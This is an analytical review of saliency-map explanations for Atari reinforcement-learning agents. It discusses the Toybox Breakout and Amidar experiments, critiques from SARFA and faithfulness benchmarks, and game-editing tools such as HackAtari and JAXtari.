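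The rule for early deaths could also produce a positive correlation by itself. When the agent dies in an altered game, its reward stops growing while the original game's reward keeps rising, and its saliency drops to zero. The differences in reward and saliency then grow together, even if the false score had no effect on the saliency map while the agent was alive. This might explain some of the positive correlations for object and Jacobian saliency, but it can't be the only cause of the results, because the correlations for perturbation saliency are slightly negative.

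The same rule makes it a little puzzling that the saliency curves are so close. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the score's average saliency is 0.20 in every unfinished game, and that 20 of the 50 altered games have ended by step 800. With the ended games counted as zero, the recorded average would be 0.12, a fall of 40%, even though no map had changed. If early deaths were common enough to lower the reward, they should have lowered the saliency curve too, unless the original games ended about as early or the score became more salient in the surviving games. Averaging only over unfinished games, and reporting how many there were at each step, would clear this up.

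### What "underdetermined" rules out

Atrey and colleagues conclude that the agent's behaviour, as measured by reward, is "underdetermined by salience". If the saliency $S$ of the score determined behaviour $B$, there would be some rule $g$ with

$$B = g(S)$$

and two games with the same $S$ would have the same $B$. In the experiment, $S$ was nearly the same across conditions while the reward differed, so no such rule exists. Someone who knows only how bright the score is can't tell how well the agent is playing, or whether the score on the screen is helping it or leading it astray.

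This is correct, but it would also be true of a perfectly accurate saliency map. Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to some pixels, while behaviour depends on the output itself. Suppose the logit for "left" is 0.02 times the displayed score and the logit for "right" is always 2.0. At a score of 40, the logit for "left" is 0.8, so the agent usually goes right. At 150, it is 3.0, so the agent usually goes left. The gradient of the "left" logit with respect to the score is 0.02 both times, so the Jacobian map would be equally bright even though the agent's preferred move reversed.

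Reward also depends only indirectly on a single frame's logits. One wrong turn in Amidar can lead the player into an enemy many steps later, so a small change in the logits can change the reward a lot.

The result therefore shows that the score's brightness on the map isn't a reliable guide to the agent's behaviour, though some of the claims in the survey come close to treating it as one. It doesn't show that the map was wrong about the network.

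### A prediction that held

The experiment can also be read as evidence for saliency maps. The maps marked the score as influential, which few people would have guessed from the rules of the game, and the agent played worse when the displayed score was false. The weakest prediction one could draw from the maps, that the score pixels matter to the agent, seems to have been right.

Like the hint pixels in the experiment by Greydanus and colleagues, the displayed score is a cue outside the action of the game. When people watched plain video of the agent that relied on the hints, 67.7% thought it was mainly using the ball. With saliency added, the same percentage named the hint pixels. In Amidar the experimenters hadn't planted the cue, so they learned something new from the maps.

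Atrey and colleagues didn't run a control, though, in which they altered something equally large that the map showed as dark, such as a patch of empty background. If random digits in a dark corner hurt the agent's play just as much, the result wouldn't support the map's emphasis on the score.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, provide a contrast of this kind, though for a different sort of network, one trained to predict the reward from the screen. They made maps by blurring regions of the screen, as in perturbation saliency. The most consistently salient region was the score in Seaquest and the ball in Breakout.

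Timing explains the difference. Seaquest updates the displayed score at the moment of the reward, so the network only has to detect that the digits have changed, not recognize them. Breakout updates its score one step late, too late to help predict that reward. When the researchers removed the score, the Breakout network's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier, so the maps had correctly indicated which network would be affected.

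Even so, the maps didn't show how much worse an agent would perform. Michaud and colleagues trained agents on the predicted reward, and the Seaquest agent that learned from the noisy predictions still earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the score was visible. They point out that multiplying every predicted reward by a large positive number changes all the outputs without changing the best behaviour, whereas swapping the rewards of the two best states could change the behaviour completely. Atrey and colleagues found much the same gap between output and behaviour.

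### Neither explanation settled

If the agent used the score as an index into a memorised route, a fixed score should harm its play about as much as a random one, because the index would never advance. A countdown from 3,000 should also harm it, because the numbers would run backwards and not match the agent's place on the route. But Atrey and colleagues single out the reset and random scores as the harmful ones, which is some evidence that the agent doesn't use the score strictly as an index.

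A looser version of this explanation is still possible. The network also sees the board, so it might need the score only to tell apart two visits to the same junction. A fixed score would then cause mistakes at some junctions and not others. Alternatively, the agent might respond to changes in the digits, which normally mean that it has just scored. Resets and random jumps would then give false signals, and a fixed score would give none. But a countdown changes the digits at every step, so its effect does not easily fit this second explanation unless the countdown reached zero early in the game and stopped.

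The idea that the agent links a rising score to reward is no better tested. It mainly concerns the critic, so an experimenter could check it by displaying different scores on the same frozen frame and recording the value estimate $V$. Atrey and colleagues don't report $V$ for the altered scores.

They also don't report the agent's path, even though their hypothesis is about the agent "following similar paths". Reward is a poor substitute for the path. Toybox records the player's position, so they could have measured how far the agent strayed from its usual route in each altered game, and at which step.

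A sharper test would display a score from later on the route. If the agent normally turns left at 120 points and right at 160, an experimenter could show 160 at the first junction. An agent with a lookup table should turn right there. If it turns left as usual, or dithers, that is evidence against a lookup table. The lookup-table explanation predicts a particular mistake in this test, but with the four false scores it predicts only that something will go wrong.

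Michaud and colleagues ran a similar test in a simple grid world, where an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block. The saliency map suggested that their reward network relied mostly on the screen after each move. From this they guessed that the network had learned a crude rule of outputting 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not, since the agent covers the block when it arrives.

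The researchers then drew screens where this rule and the true one give different answers. With no goal on the screen, the network output a value close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two goals, one of them under the agent, it output about 0. With many goals, its output was negative, so the researchers refined their guess to say that the network subtracts reward when goal blocks are present. The idea came from the saliency map, but it became convincing only when the network made the errors that idea predicted.

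### Is a false score a fat-hand intervention?

The fall in reward is good evidence that the agent uses the score only if the edit didn't disturb the agent in some other way. Overwriting the score deliberately changes the concept of interest but leaves the lines, the player and the enemies where they are, so in one sense it is a very clean edit.

Altering the displayed score can also create screens that never occur in normal play. The score normally rises as lines are coloured in, so a score of 150 never appears over an untouched board. A score of 3,000 also has more digits than one of 40 and covers more pixels. The agent may therefore play badly because the screen is unfamiliar, rather than because it relied on the score. This is plausible, since Witty and colleagues' DQN agent collapsed after they coloured in a single line.

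I would expect unfamiliarity to hurt most in the countdown, which begins with a number far above the others.

The random scores stay between 1 and 200, and many of those numbers probably appeared in training. Atrey and colleagues single out the random scores and not the countdown, so unfamiliar digits are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the score doesn't match the board in any of the four conditions, and this could explain some of the harm in each.

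A less drastic edit would display the score from a few steps earlier. The digits would be familiar and rise in the normal order, only slightly behind the board. If the agent still died early, that would be strong evidence that it depends on the score.

### Agents that never see the score

If the score is hidden throughout training, the agent never gets used to seeing it, so images without the score are not unfamiliar. Zahavy and colleagues proposed this in 2016 to test whether reliance on the score keeps agents from clearing Breakout's second wall.

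Hiding the score digits from the start of training tests whether an agent can do as well without them. The Amidar test instead shows a false score to an agent that is already trained, to find out whether it relies on the digits. An agent might rely heavily on the score when it is displayed and still learn to play well without it.

Some researchers have hidden the score for other reasons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learned from a predicted reward. It covers the score with a black background in all seven of its Atari games so that the predictor can't read the reward off the screen, and also blanks out the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. The description of this precaution includes no comparison with agents that could see the score.

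*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* mentions that reducing the screen to 84 by 84 pixels removed the score in most games as a side effect. Michaud and colleagues used the same size, but the score was still visible to their Seaquest network, so size alone doesn't determine whether the score is visible. Anyone comparing saliency maps across papers should check whether the score was visible to both agents.

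The closest thing to the experiment that Zahavy and colleagues wanted is a small table in Michaud and colleagues' paper. They trained PPO agents for 10 million steps with and without the displayed score, on either the true reward or the predicted one:

| Game and training reward | Score displayed | Score removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, true reward | 360.3 | 258.5 | −28% |
| Breakout, predicted reward | 141.9 | 90.1 | −37% |
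| Seaquest, true reward | 1,746 | 934 | −47% |
| Seaquest, predicted reward | 712 | 540 | −24% |

The agents did worse without the score in all four comparisons. In the Breakout row with predicted reward, removing the score didn't change the predictions, so the drop must come from what the agent itself could see, or from luck.

The differences may well be due to chance. The table gives one figure per condition with no measure of spread, and agents that differ only in their random seed can earn very different scores. If showing the score made no difference, agents that could see it would still do better in all four of four independent comparisons one time in sixteen. The results also leave the question about the second wall open, because if the returns are in game points, the Breakout agents' average score was too low to have cleared the first wall.

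Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, got the opposite result when they tested agents on new levels. They trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, where the player runs from left to right and earns reward for distance covered. Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner. When the researchers covered these with a black rectangle during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these modest gains are probably real.

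Song and colleagues also did the reverse and trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached a reward of 5,000, the level at which they normally stopped training. This is the best evidence that such a display can guide an agent through a memorised route, since the agent could see nothing else. It doesn't show that an agent with the whole screen would use the display in the same way. A timer is also a better guide to position in the route than Amidar's score, because it keeps advancing while the player isn't earning points.

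The two sets of results are compatible. A score or timer that always accompanies the same events in the training game can help an agent there but hurt its performance on levels where that correlation doesn't hold. Zahavy and colleagues' worry about overfitting implies this pattern, but nobody appears to have shown both effects in a single game.

In Amidar, hiding the score might not stop an agent from memorising its route. The coloured lines also show how far the player has got, so a network could use them instead of the score to track its place in the route. To test this, researchers could train several agents with the score and several without, then colour in a line or two before play. This would show whether the agents trained without the score depend more on the lines.

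## Does "exploratory, not explanatory" follow? The argument and the replies

The three case studies support the modest conclusion that a saliency map can't establish an explanation of an agent's behaviour without other evidence. They give much weaker support to the stronger conclusion that the maps are untrustworthy. Atrey and colleagues state both, writing in their discussion that saliency maps "alone cannot be reliably used to infer explanations" and in their closing section that the maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between semantic concepts and agent behavior".

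The word "alone" matters, because they go on to recommend combining saliency maps with other explanation methods or with experiments like their own. The methods they mention include generating screens on which the agent would choose a different action, splitting the reward into components a person can understand, and writing the agent's policy in a readable programming language. Greydanus and colleagues, who introduced perturbation saliency, had already written that explaining an agent would take "not one, but many techniques". So the modest version is not very controversial, even among people who make the maps.

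### The argument as numbered premises

Atrey and colleagues don't set out their argument formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. To explain behaviour with a saliency map is to claim that a concept is salient because the agent has learned a certain representation, and that this representation produces the behaviour.
2. The network stays fixed during a test. If the representation is what makes the concept salient, the concept should stay about equally salient after an edit that leaves it intact.
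3. In Breakout, the saliency around the tunnel changed when the tunnel moved.
4. In Amidar, the saliency of the displayed score hardly changed when false scores changed the agent's reward.
5. In Amidar, the researchers had the impression that nearby enemies were more salient, but their measurements didn't bear this out.
6. So in all three cases, an explanation that looked reasonable on the maps failed or lost its support under testing.
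7. Most other explanations that researchers have drawn from saliency maps have the same form, and few come with a test.
8. Therefore, saliency maps are a source of hypotheses about an agent and not a way of confirming them.

Premise 2 is the weakest, because a fixed network can have separate weights for separate parts of the screen. Premise 5 depends on correlations too uncertain to settle the matter.

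The modest conclusion hardly depends on either of them. One map that fits two different explanations is enough to support it, however many games the researchers test. The map with a bright patch at the left of Breakout's wall already fits two. The Breakout experiment adds evidence that the ambiguity is real, because the saliency did depend on where the tunnel was.

The stronger conclusion depends on how often such explanations fail, which three cases can't establish. Atrey and colleagues found their hypotheses by watching episodes and noting "atypical, interesting or popular" behaviours, so the three aren't a random sample of the claims in the literature. Even if they were a random sample, and all three had clearly failed, a true failure rate of 37% would produce three failures out of three about one time in twenty.

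### Inaccurate maps and over-read maps

A saliency map can mislead people in two ways. It can be unfaithful, marking pixels that don't affect the network's output or omitting pixels that do. Or it can be accurate about the pixels, but people infer too much from it about the network's concepts and strategies. A better method might fix the first problem, but people could still infer too much from a perfect map.

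Image classification provides a clear example of unfaithfulness. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, show that most methods in the family that includes Grad-CAM can assign importance to parts of an image that the classifier can't see. Reading such a map more cautiously wouldn't help. None of the Toybox tests used this family of methods, and none of them shows a comparable error:

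| Case study | Evidence that the map was unfaithful | Evidence that people over-read it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout tunnel | None, because nobody measured where the agent sent the ball | Fairly good: the explanation was about tunnels in general, but saliency depended on location |
| Amidar score | None: false scores hurt the agent's play, as the map would suggest | Good, if someone takes brightness to show how the agent uses the score |
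| Amidar enemies | None, because nobody measured whether moving an enemy changed the agent's actions | Mixed: object saliency gave little support to the pattern, but perturbation saliency showed it weakly |

The case studies therefore suggest that people over-read the maps. Much of Atrey and colleagues' discussion is about the people looking at the maps, although "cannot be trusted" seems to blame the maps themselves. They mention that observers tend to see associations that aren't there, and that causes are hard to work out when many things change together over time. They also point out that an agent may divide up the game differently than its programmers did. An agent might, for example, treat "a gap on the left" and "few bricks on the left" as the same thing. A faithful map of that agent would still confuse anyone looking for tunnels.

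To test whether a saliency map is faithful, experimenters need some independent knowledge of what the network depends on. They can build a dependence into the agent, or damage the network and check whether the map changes.

### A planted cue as a positive control

In laboratory work, a positive control is a sample known to contain the substance a test should detect. If the test misses it, the test doesn't work. The hint-pixel experiment, in which some agents could read an expert's moves from the top of the screen, played this role for perturbation saliency. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Greydanus and colleagues say a secondary aim was to check, in a more controlled setting, whether the maps reflect what their agents attend to.

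The random hints that the control agents saw also served as a negative control. If the maps had highlighted those hints too, the highlighting might have come from the hints being conspicuous, whether or not the agent used them. The clear difference between the agents in all three games (Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout) is evidence against that explanation. However, Greydanus and colleagues judged the difference by eye and give no saliency figures for the hint pixels.

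The survey of 31 students tested whether non-experts could use the maps to spot the Breakout agent that relied on the hints. Converted from percentages into people, their answers were:

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Plain video | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 11 | 18 |
| Hint-reading agent | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

At least seven students therefore switched to the right answer. In their free responses, students generally said they had changed their minds after seeing that the other agent attended mainly to "the green dots". But even with the maps, 13 of the 31 didn't choose the control agent.

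Everyone saw the plain clips first, so some of the improvement could come from watching the same agents twice. A group that watched the plain clips both times would have ruled this out. The comments about green dots make it likely that the maps caused most of the change.

This is good evidence that perturbation saliency can reveal a strong dependence on a known cue, which counts against any claim that saliency maps are generally unfaithful. The map also comes close to explaining the behaviour here, since "it copies the hints" is a fair account of how the agent plays. But if someone found the green dots in an unfamiliar game, the map would show them only that the agent depended on the dots. They would still have to work out that the dots encoded an expert's moves.

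The answers about the control agent are closer to the usual situation. Thirteen students thought it mainly used the ball without saliency maps, and 10 thought so with them. Greydanus and colleagues suggest the number fell because the maps showed the agent tracking the paddle, the ball and the bricks at once. That may be accurate, but it leaves open how the agent combines them.

### Explaining the chosen action

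A map can also accurately measure the wrong quantity. Perturbation saliency adds up changes in the outputs for all actions, while people usually want to know why the agent took one of them. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, criticise earlier maps on these grounds and propose SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) as an alternative.

Their main example is a chess position in which White's bishop traps Black's queen and rook. White's queen plays no part in the plan, but removing it would make every move worse, so the older methods mark it as salient. They also mark a black pawn whose removal would improve a different move. SARFA is designed to leave both pieces unmarked.

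It measures how much a change to the state lowers the softmax probability of the chosen action $\hat{a}$:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

It then leaves out the chosen action and compares the probabilities of the remaining ones before and after the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how different these two sets of probabilities are. SARFA combines the results as follows:

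$$K = \frac{1}{1+D} \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

$S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, so it is low if either is low. A feature gets a high score only if changing it makes the chosen action less attractive without much change in the relative preferences among the other actions.

Take the made-up Breakout example from earlier, in which blurring the ball lowers the probability of going right from 58% to 33%. Here $\Delta p$ is 0.25, $D$ is 0.04 and $K$ is 0.96, which gives a SARFA score of 0.39. If a blur raised all four logits by 0.5, no probability would change and the score would be 0. Perturbation saliency is 0.50 in both cases. (Puri and colleagues apply the formula to Q-values, but the arithmetic is the same.)

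To find out whether the maps help people, they gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles, either without a map or with one of three kinds:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Perturbation saliency | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Object saliency | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

On these figures, the older maps were worse than no map. But in the text, Puri and colleagues describe object saliency as marginally better than no map, so the figures, the text or both must be wrong. They also don't report how much the results varied between players.

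The result is about solving chess puzzles, which isn't the same as understanding an agent. A map that marks the pieces involved in the correct move gives away part of the answer, even if it misrepresents how the program found the move.

Another of their tests is closer to the Toybox experiments. They asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, removed from each position a piece that the players had considered unimportant, and drew the maps again. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the agreement between SARFA and the players was 0.92 both before and after the removal. This suggests that saliency can remain stable after an edit that shouldn't matter, unlike the saliency around the Breakout tunnel. But 0.92 is a single figure for the whole set, so individual maps may have changed. Also, the chess program was Stockfish 10, which searches ahead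 and scores positions with a heuristic, so the result is weak evidence about the representations that a trained network learns.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA can't show when an absence matters, such as an empty square in chess, because it works by removing information. This is a problem in Breakout, where a tunnel is an absence of bricks. Object saliency has a similar problem because a tunnel contains no object to paint over. Blurring may do better because it can smear the neighbouring bricks into the gap. However, Puri and colleagues count blurring as removing information too.

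They also concede that a saliency map explains one decision in one situation, with no "guarantee that the explanation is applicable to a different scenario". This supports the modest conclusion but undermines premise 2, because if a map describes only one frame, a different map for an edited frame needn't mean that either is wrong. That defence works for someone who only wants to know what affected one move, but not for a researcher who claims that an agent aims at tunnels, since that claim covers many situations.

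### A benchmark without manual inspection

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that Atrey and colleagues relied on "manual inspection" of the maps both to form their hypotheses and to check them. This is a fair criticism of the Breakout study, where the evidence is a set of pictures. It is less fair to the Amidar studies, which measured average saliency in boxes, calculated correlations and, for the displayed score, recorded reward. Forming a hypothesis by eye doesn't invalidate the later test, but it affects how far the result generalises.

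The alternative that Huber and colleagues propose is to measure faithfulness automatically. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods on 1,000 states from each game. Two were perturbation saliency and SARFA. The other three come from image classification:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square patch of the screen at a time with a single colour.
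- RISE covers many random areas at once and averages the results.
- LIME divides the screen into segments, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the agent's outputs.

One of their tests, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018, replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output layer back, and redraws the map after each layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a lot.

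Most of the maps changed, but perturbation saliency changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized. This is a serious weakness because that layer converts the network's features into a value for each action. Huber and colleagues tried covering regions in black instead of blurring them, which made little difference. They also tried counting only the change in the chosen action's output, which made the map depend much more on the learned weights. This second result supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of adding up the changes over all actions.

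A short calculation suggests why. Let $\Delta h$ be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and $W$ the matrix of output weights. Perturbation saliency is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $m$ actions, the average saliency is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\right] = \frac{m\sigma^2}{2}\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

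With a random output layer, the map therefore shows roughly how much each blur disturbs the last hidden layer. If the trained network's map looks similar, it also mostly shows this disturbance and reveals little about how the network turns features into a choice of action.

This is the best evidence in the replies that one of the methods Atrey and colleagues tested is partly unfaithful. But it may not apply equally to their A2C agents, because all of a DQN agent's outputs tend to rise and fall with the value of the situation, while an A2C agent has a separate output for that value.

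Their other test starts with the whole screen covered and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, or about 1.2% of the screen, beginning with the most salient. After each step, it records the network's output for the action the agent chose on the full screen. If the map ranks the pixels well, this output rises early and the area under its curve is large. Huber and colleagues covered the screen either in black or with random pixels, and used randomly generated maps as a baseline. The table gives the average area when they measured the action's advantage, which is more relevant to the choice of action than the value of the situation:

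| Game | Covering | Perturbation saliency | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Black | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Random | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | Black | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Breakout | Random | −1.52 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | Black | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Frostbite | Random | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | Black | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
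| Space Invaders | Random | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA easily beats the random map in all four games with black covering but loses to it in all four with random pixels, although the losses are small compared with the variation between states. When Huber and colleagues made the SARFA maps with blurring instead, the Ms. Pac-Man figure for random covering rose to 1.12, but performance with black covering fell to about the level of random maps.

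So the test partly measures whether the experimenter used similar coverings to draw the map and to score it. Huber and colleagues had also tuned the methods on the same kind of test, which should have favoured them over random maps. For three of the methods, they tried 4,918 combinations of settings. They conclude that no method suits every situation.

Neither test addresses claims about concepts. One agent might recognise tunnels anywhere, while another responds only to gaps on the left. On a frame with a tunnel at the left, uncovering the tunnel first could raise both agents' outputs early, so both maps would score well. To tell the agents apart, an experimenter would have to move the tunnel, as Atrey and colleagues did.

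The benchmark and the case studies are therefore complementary. A researcher who wants to explain an agent with a saliency map needs the map to be faithful and the interpretation to hold when the game is changed. Huber and colleagues come close to saying this. They accept that showing people a saliency map may not be a suitable final explanation, and argue that faithfulness matters even more when the map is part of a larger explanation. They also note that comparing SARFA maps with the pieces chosen by chess experts measures agreement with human reasoning, not with the agent's.

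One of their observations bears on the displayed score in Amidar. None of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the in-game score, while the other methods regularly did. They explain that the score is a good indicator of the value of the current state. (This observation also came from manual inspection, which suggests that looking at maps has its uses.)

If the same is true in Amidar, the score may have looked bright because it affects the network's estimate of how well the game is going, rather than because it helps the agent choose between left and right. But false scores made the agent play worse, so the score seemed to affect its actions too. It would be useful to draw SARFA maps for that agent, because if they left the score dark, they would probably be omitting something that affects how it plays.

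### Using the maps to find programming errors

*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* contains a good example of exploratory use. A network with separate branches for value and advantage scored 3,000 to 3,500 points despite several programming errors. A similar network scored about the same, so the score gave no reason to suspect a problem. The researchers then applied guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network. The maps suggested that only the advantage branch was learning properly, because the gradients in the value branch were strong but chaotic. They found two errors there, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the branches.

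Another of their agents wasn't learning. They examined the gradients of each layer and found that learning stopped at a set of bidirectional layers. When they replaced these with a standard memory layer, the agent immediately began to learn.

In both cases the maps suggested where to look. The code confirmed the suspicion in one case and the repaired agent did in the other, so nobody had to infer the agent's strategy from a bright patch on a map.

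Guided backpropagation is itself disputed. Adebayo and colleagues found that it partly reconstructs the image, much like an edge detector, whatever the classifier has learned. The 2020 paper argues that this isn't true in reinforcement learning, and the errors it uncovered are some evidence for that, since an edge detector would be unlikely to expose a badly connected layer. However, the paper finds plain gradients, which Atrey and colleagues tested as Jacobian saliency, too noisy to be of much use for debugging.

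### Two games, one algorithm and no memory

Atrey and colleagues tested A2C agents in Breakout and Amidar. They say their approach extends easily to other tasks with image input. That is plausible for the method, but the results may not generalize, because whether saliency follows a tunnel in Breakout depends on what a particular agent has learned.

This matters for the claims in their survey, most of which are about other kinds of agent. Greydanus and colleagues described the "tunneling mode" in an A3C agent with memory. A test on an A2C agent can show that a tunnel explanation is sometimes wrong, but not that it was wrong about the A3C agent. Greydanus and colleagues published their trained agents, which Puri and colleagues later reused, so someone could run the tunnel test on the original Breakout agent.

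Memory would complicate such a test. In a preliminary experiment, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the numbers in their agents' memory by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Moving the tunnel partway through a game would leave traces of the old wall in the agent's memory, so editing the wall at the start of an episode would be safer.

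The case studies also don't test attention maps, only the other three kinds of map in the survey. The point that one map can fit several explanations applies to attention maps too, but the case studies can't show how often people misread them.

The choice of games may also have made it easier to read too much into the maps. In both Breakout and Amidar, an agent can do well by tying its behaviour to particular places or scores. The 2025 tests on altered games found that small changes disrupt play in many other Atari games too, but an agent would benefit more from learning general concepts in a game that changes its layout every episode. If saliency followed the relevant object in such a game, that would suggest the Breakout result was due more to Breakout than to saliency maps.

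## Altering the original games through their memory: HackAtari

The Toybox team had to rewrite every game it wanted to edit, which limited the team to three games. Another approach runs the original game in ALE and changes its memory during play. That memory has 128 numbered cells, and their values determine what the game draws and what happens next.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) relies on two earlier projects, AtariARI and OCAtari, which had identified the memory cells that hold the position, colour or visibility of many objects. Once someone knows the right cell, changing the object takes a line or two of code.

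### Painting the cars black in Freeway

In Freeway the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and scores a point for each crossing. The colours of the cars are in cells 77 to 86. An experimenter can test whether a trained agent depends on those colours as follows:

1. Start the ordinary game in ALE and load the trained agent.
2. At every step, write 0, the code for black, into cells 77 to 86.
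3. Let the game draw the next frame from the altered memory. The cars are now black but move as before.
4. Give the agent that frame, let it act, and repeat until the game ends.
5. Compare the score with the agent's score in the unaltered game.

Delfosse and colleagues' PPO agents averaged 31.4 points in the ordinary game and 24.6 with black cars. Agents trained with black cars from the start averaged 32.7, so the change doesn't make the game harder to learn.

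Other edits, such as loading a different maze in Ms. Pac-Man, need to happen only once, when the game resets. HackAtari can also replace the game's reward, for example with one for rescuing divers in Seaquest.

Experimenters have to check that an edit to memory lasts, much as Toybox users have to with Amidar's enemies. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but only overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle. The game replaces a new value in cell 50 at the next step without using it.

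### Editing the memory or rewriting the game

A big advantage of memory editing is that it starts from the original game, which most published Atari agents trained on. Researchers can test those agents directly, without assuming that a finding about a copy also holds for the original.

HackAtari's main limitation is that it can change only what the game keeps in memory. In the platform game Kangaroo, for example, it can remove the monkeys that attack the player, but it can't move the ladders because they are fixed in the program.

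Like Toybox, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the games instead of altering the originals. It reimplements more than 45 Atari games in JAX, a Python library whose programs can run on graphics processors. As in Toybox, a script can edit each game's state between steps. JAXtari also lets users move Kangaroo's ladders, replace the pictures of objects and change the rules.

| | Toybox | HackAtari | JAXtari |
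|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the unaltered game | Close copy | Original program | Close copy |
| Games | 3 | More than 33 | More than 45 |
| What an experimenter can edit | Any stored variable, and some rules | Only what is in the console's memory | Variables, rules and pictures |
| Main risk | The copy may differ from the original | The game may undo the edit, or a cell may affect something else | The copy may differ from the original |

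The count for HackAtari dates from May 2025, when it had more than 224 variations.

To check their copies, the JAXtari team had one language model write a specification of each game from documentation and the original manuals, and a second model compare it with the code. Manuals can be wrong, so people also played the original and the copy side by side. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo, the code removes a block from the igloo when the player reverses the direction of the ice, unless the igloo is complete. The comparison flagged this rule because it was missing from the specification, and a person confirmed that the original game has it too.

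PPO agents learned at similar rates in the JAXtari and ALE versions, and their final scores were of the same order of magnitude, which is a loose standard for agreement. Delfosse and colleagues warn that JAXtari isn't a drop-in substitute for ALE, and they don't expect an agent trained in one to work in the other without retraining.

JAXtari's speed may matter more for tests of explanations. On one graphics processor, PPO agents trained from pixels finished 100 million steps in 32 minutes on average. Training ten or twenty agents for a tunnel test would therefore take fairly little computing time, whereas the Toybox studies of tunnels tested one or two agents.

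### Simpler games, lower scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* used HackAtari to test agents on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. An agent may fail a harder game because it lacks the skill, but that explanation is less plausible if the game has become easier.

The agents were trained with six algorithms: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO, and IMPALA (an actor-critic method that collects experience from many games in parallel). Other researchers had trained most of the agents and made them public. All had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, and they played 30 episodes of each version.

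For the human comparison, the researchers analysed data from 128 people, who each played one of 15 games. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

These are some of the scores, with the original game first and the altered game second:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
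| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
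| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers subtracted the score $R$ of an agent that acts at random from the player's score $M$, and calculated the relative change:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{alt}} - R_{\text{alt}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and a random player averages −20.6 in both versions. PPO's margin over random play falls 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6. IMPALA's margin falls 10%, and human players' margin rises 55%.

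IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human study, and the other algorithms did even worse. People improved on 13 of the games and got worse on two, Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist.

The human improvement is probably overstated. Everyone played the altered version last, after nearly half an hour with the game, so some of the gain must come from practice. A group that played the original twice would have shown how much. People also started with much lower scores, so they had less room to fall. In Breakout, IMPALA's score fell by three quarters but was still about seven times the human average. The steep drops in the agents' scores don't depend on the comparison with people, though.

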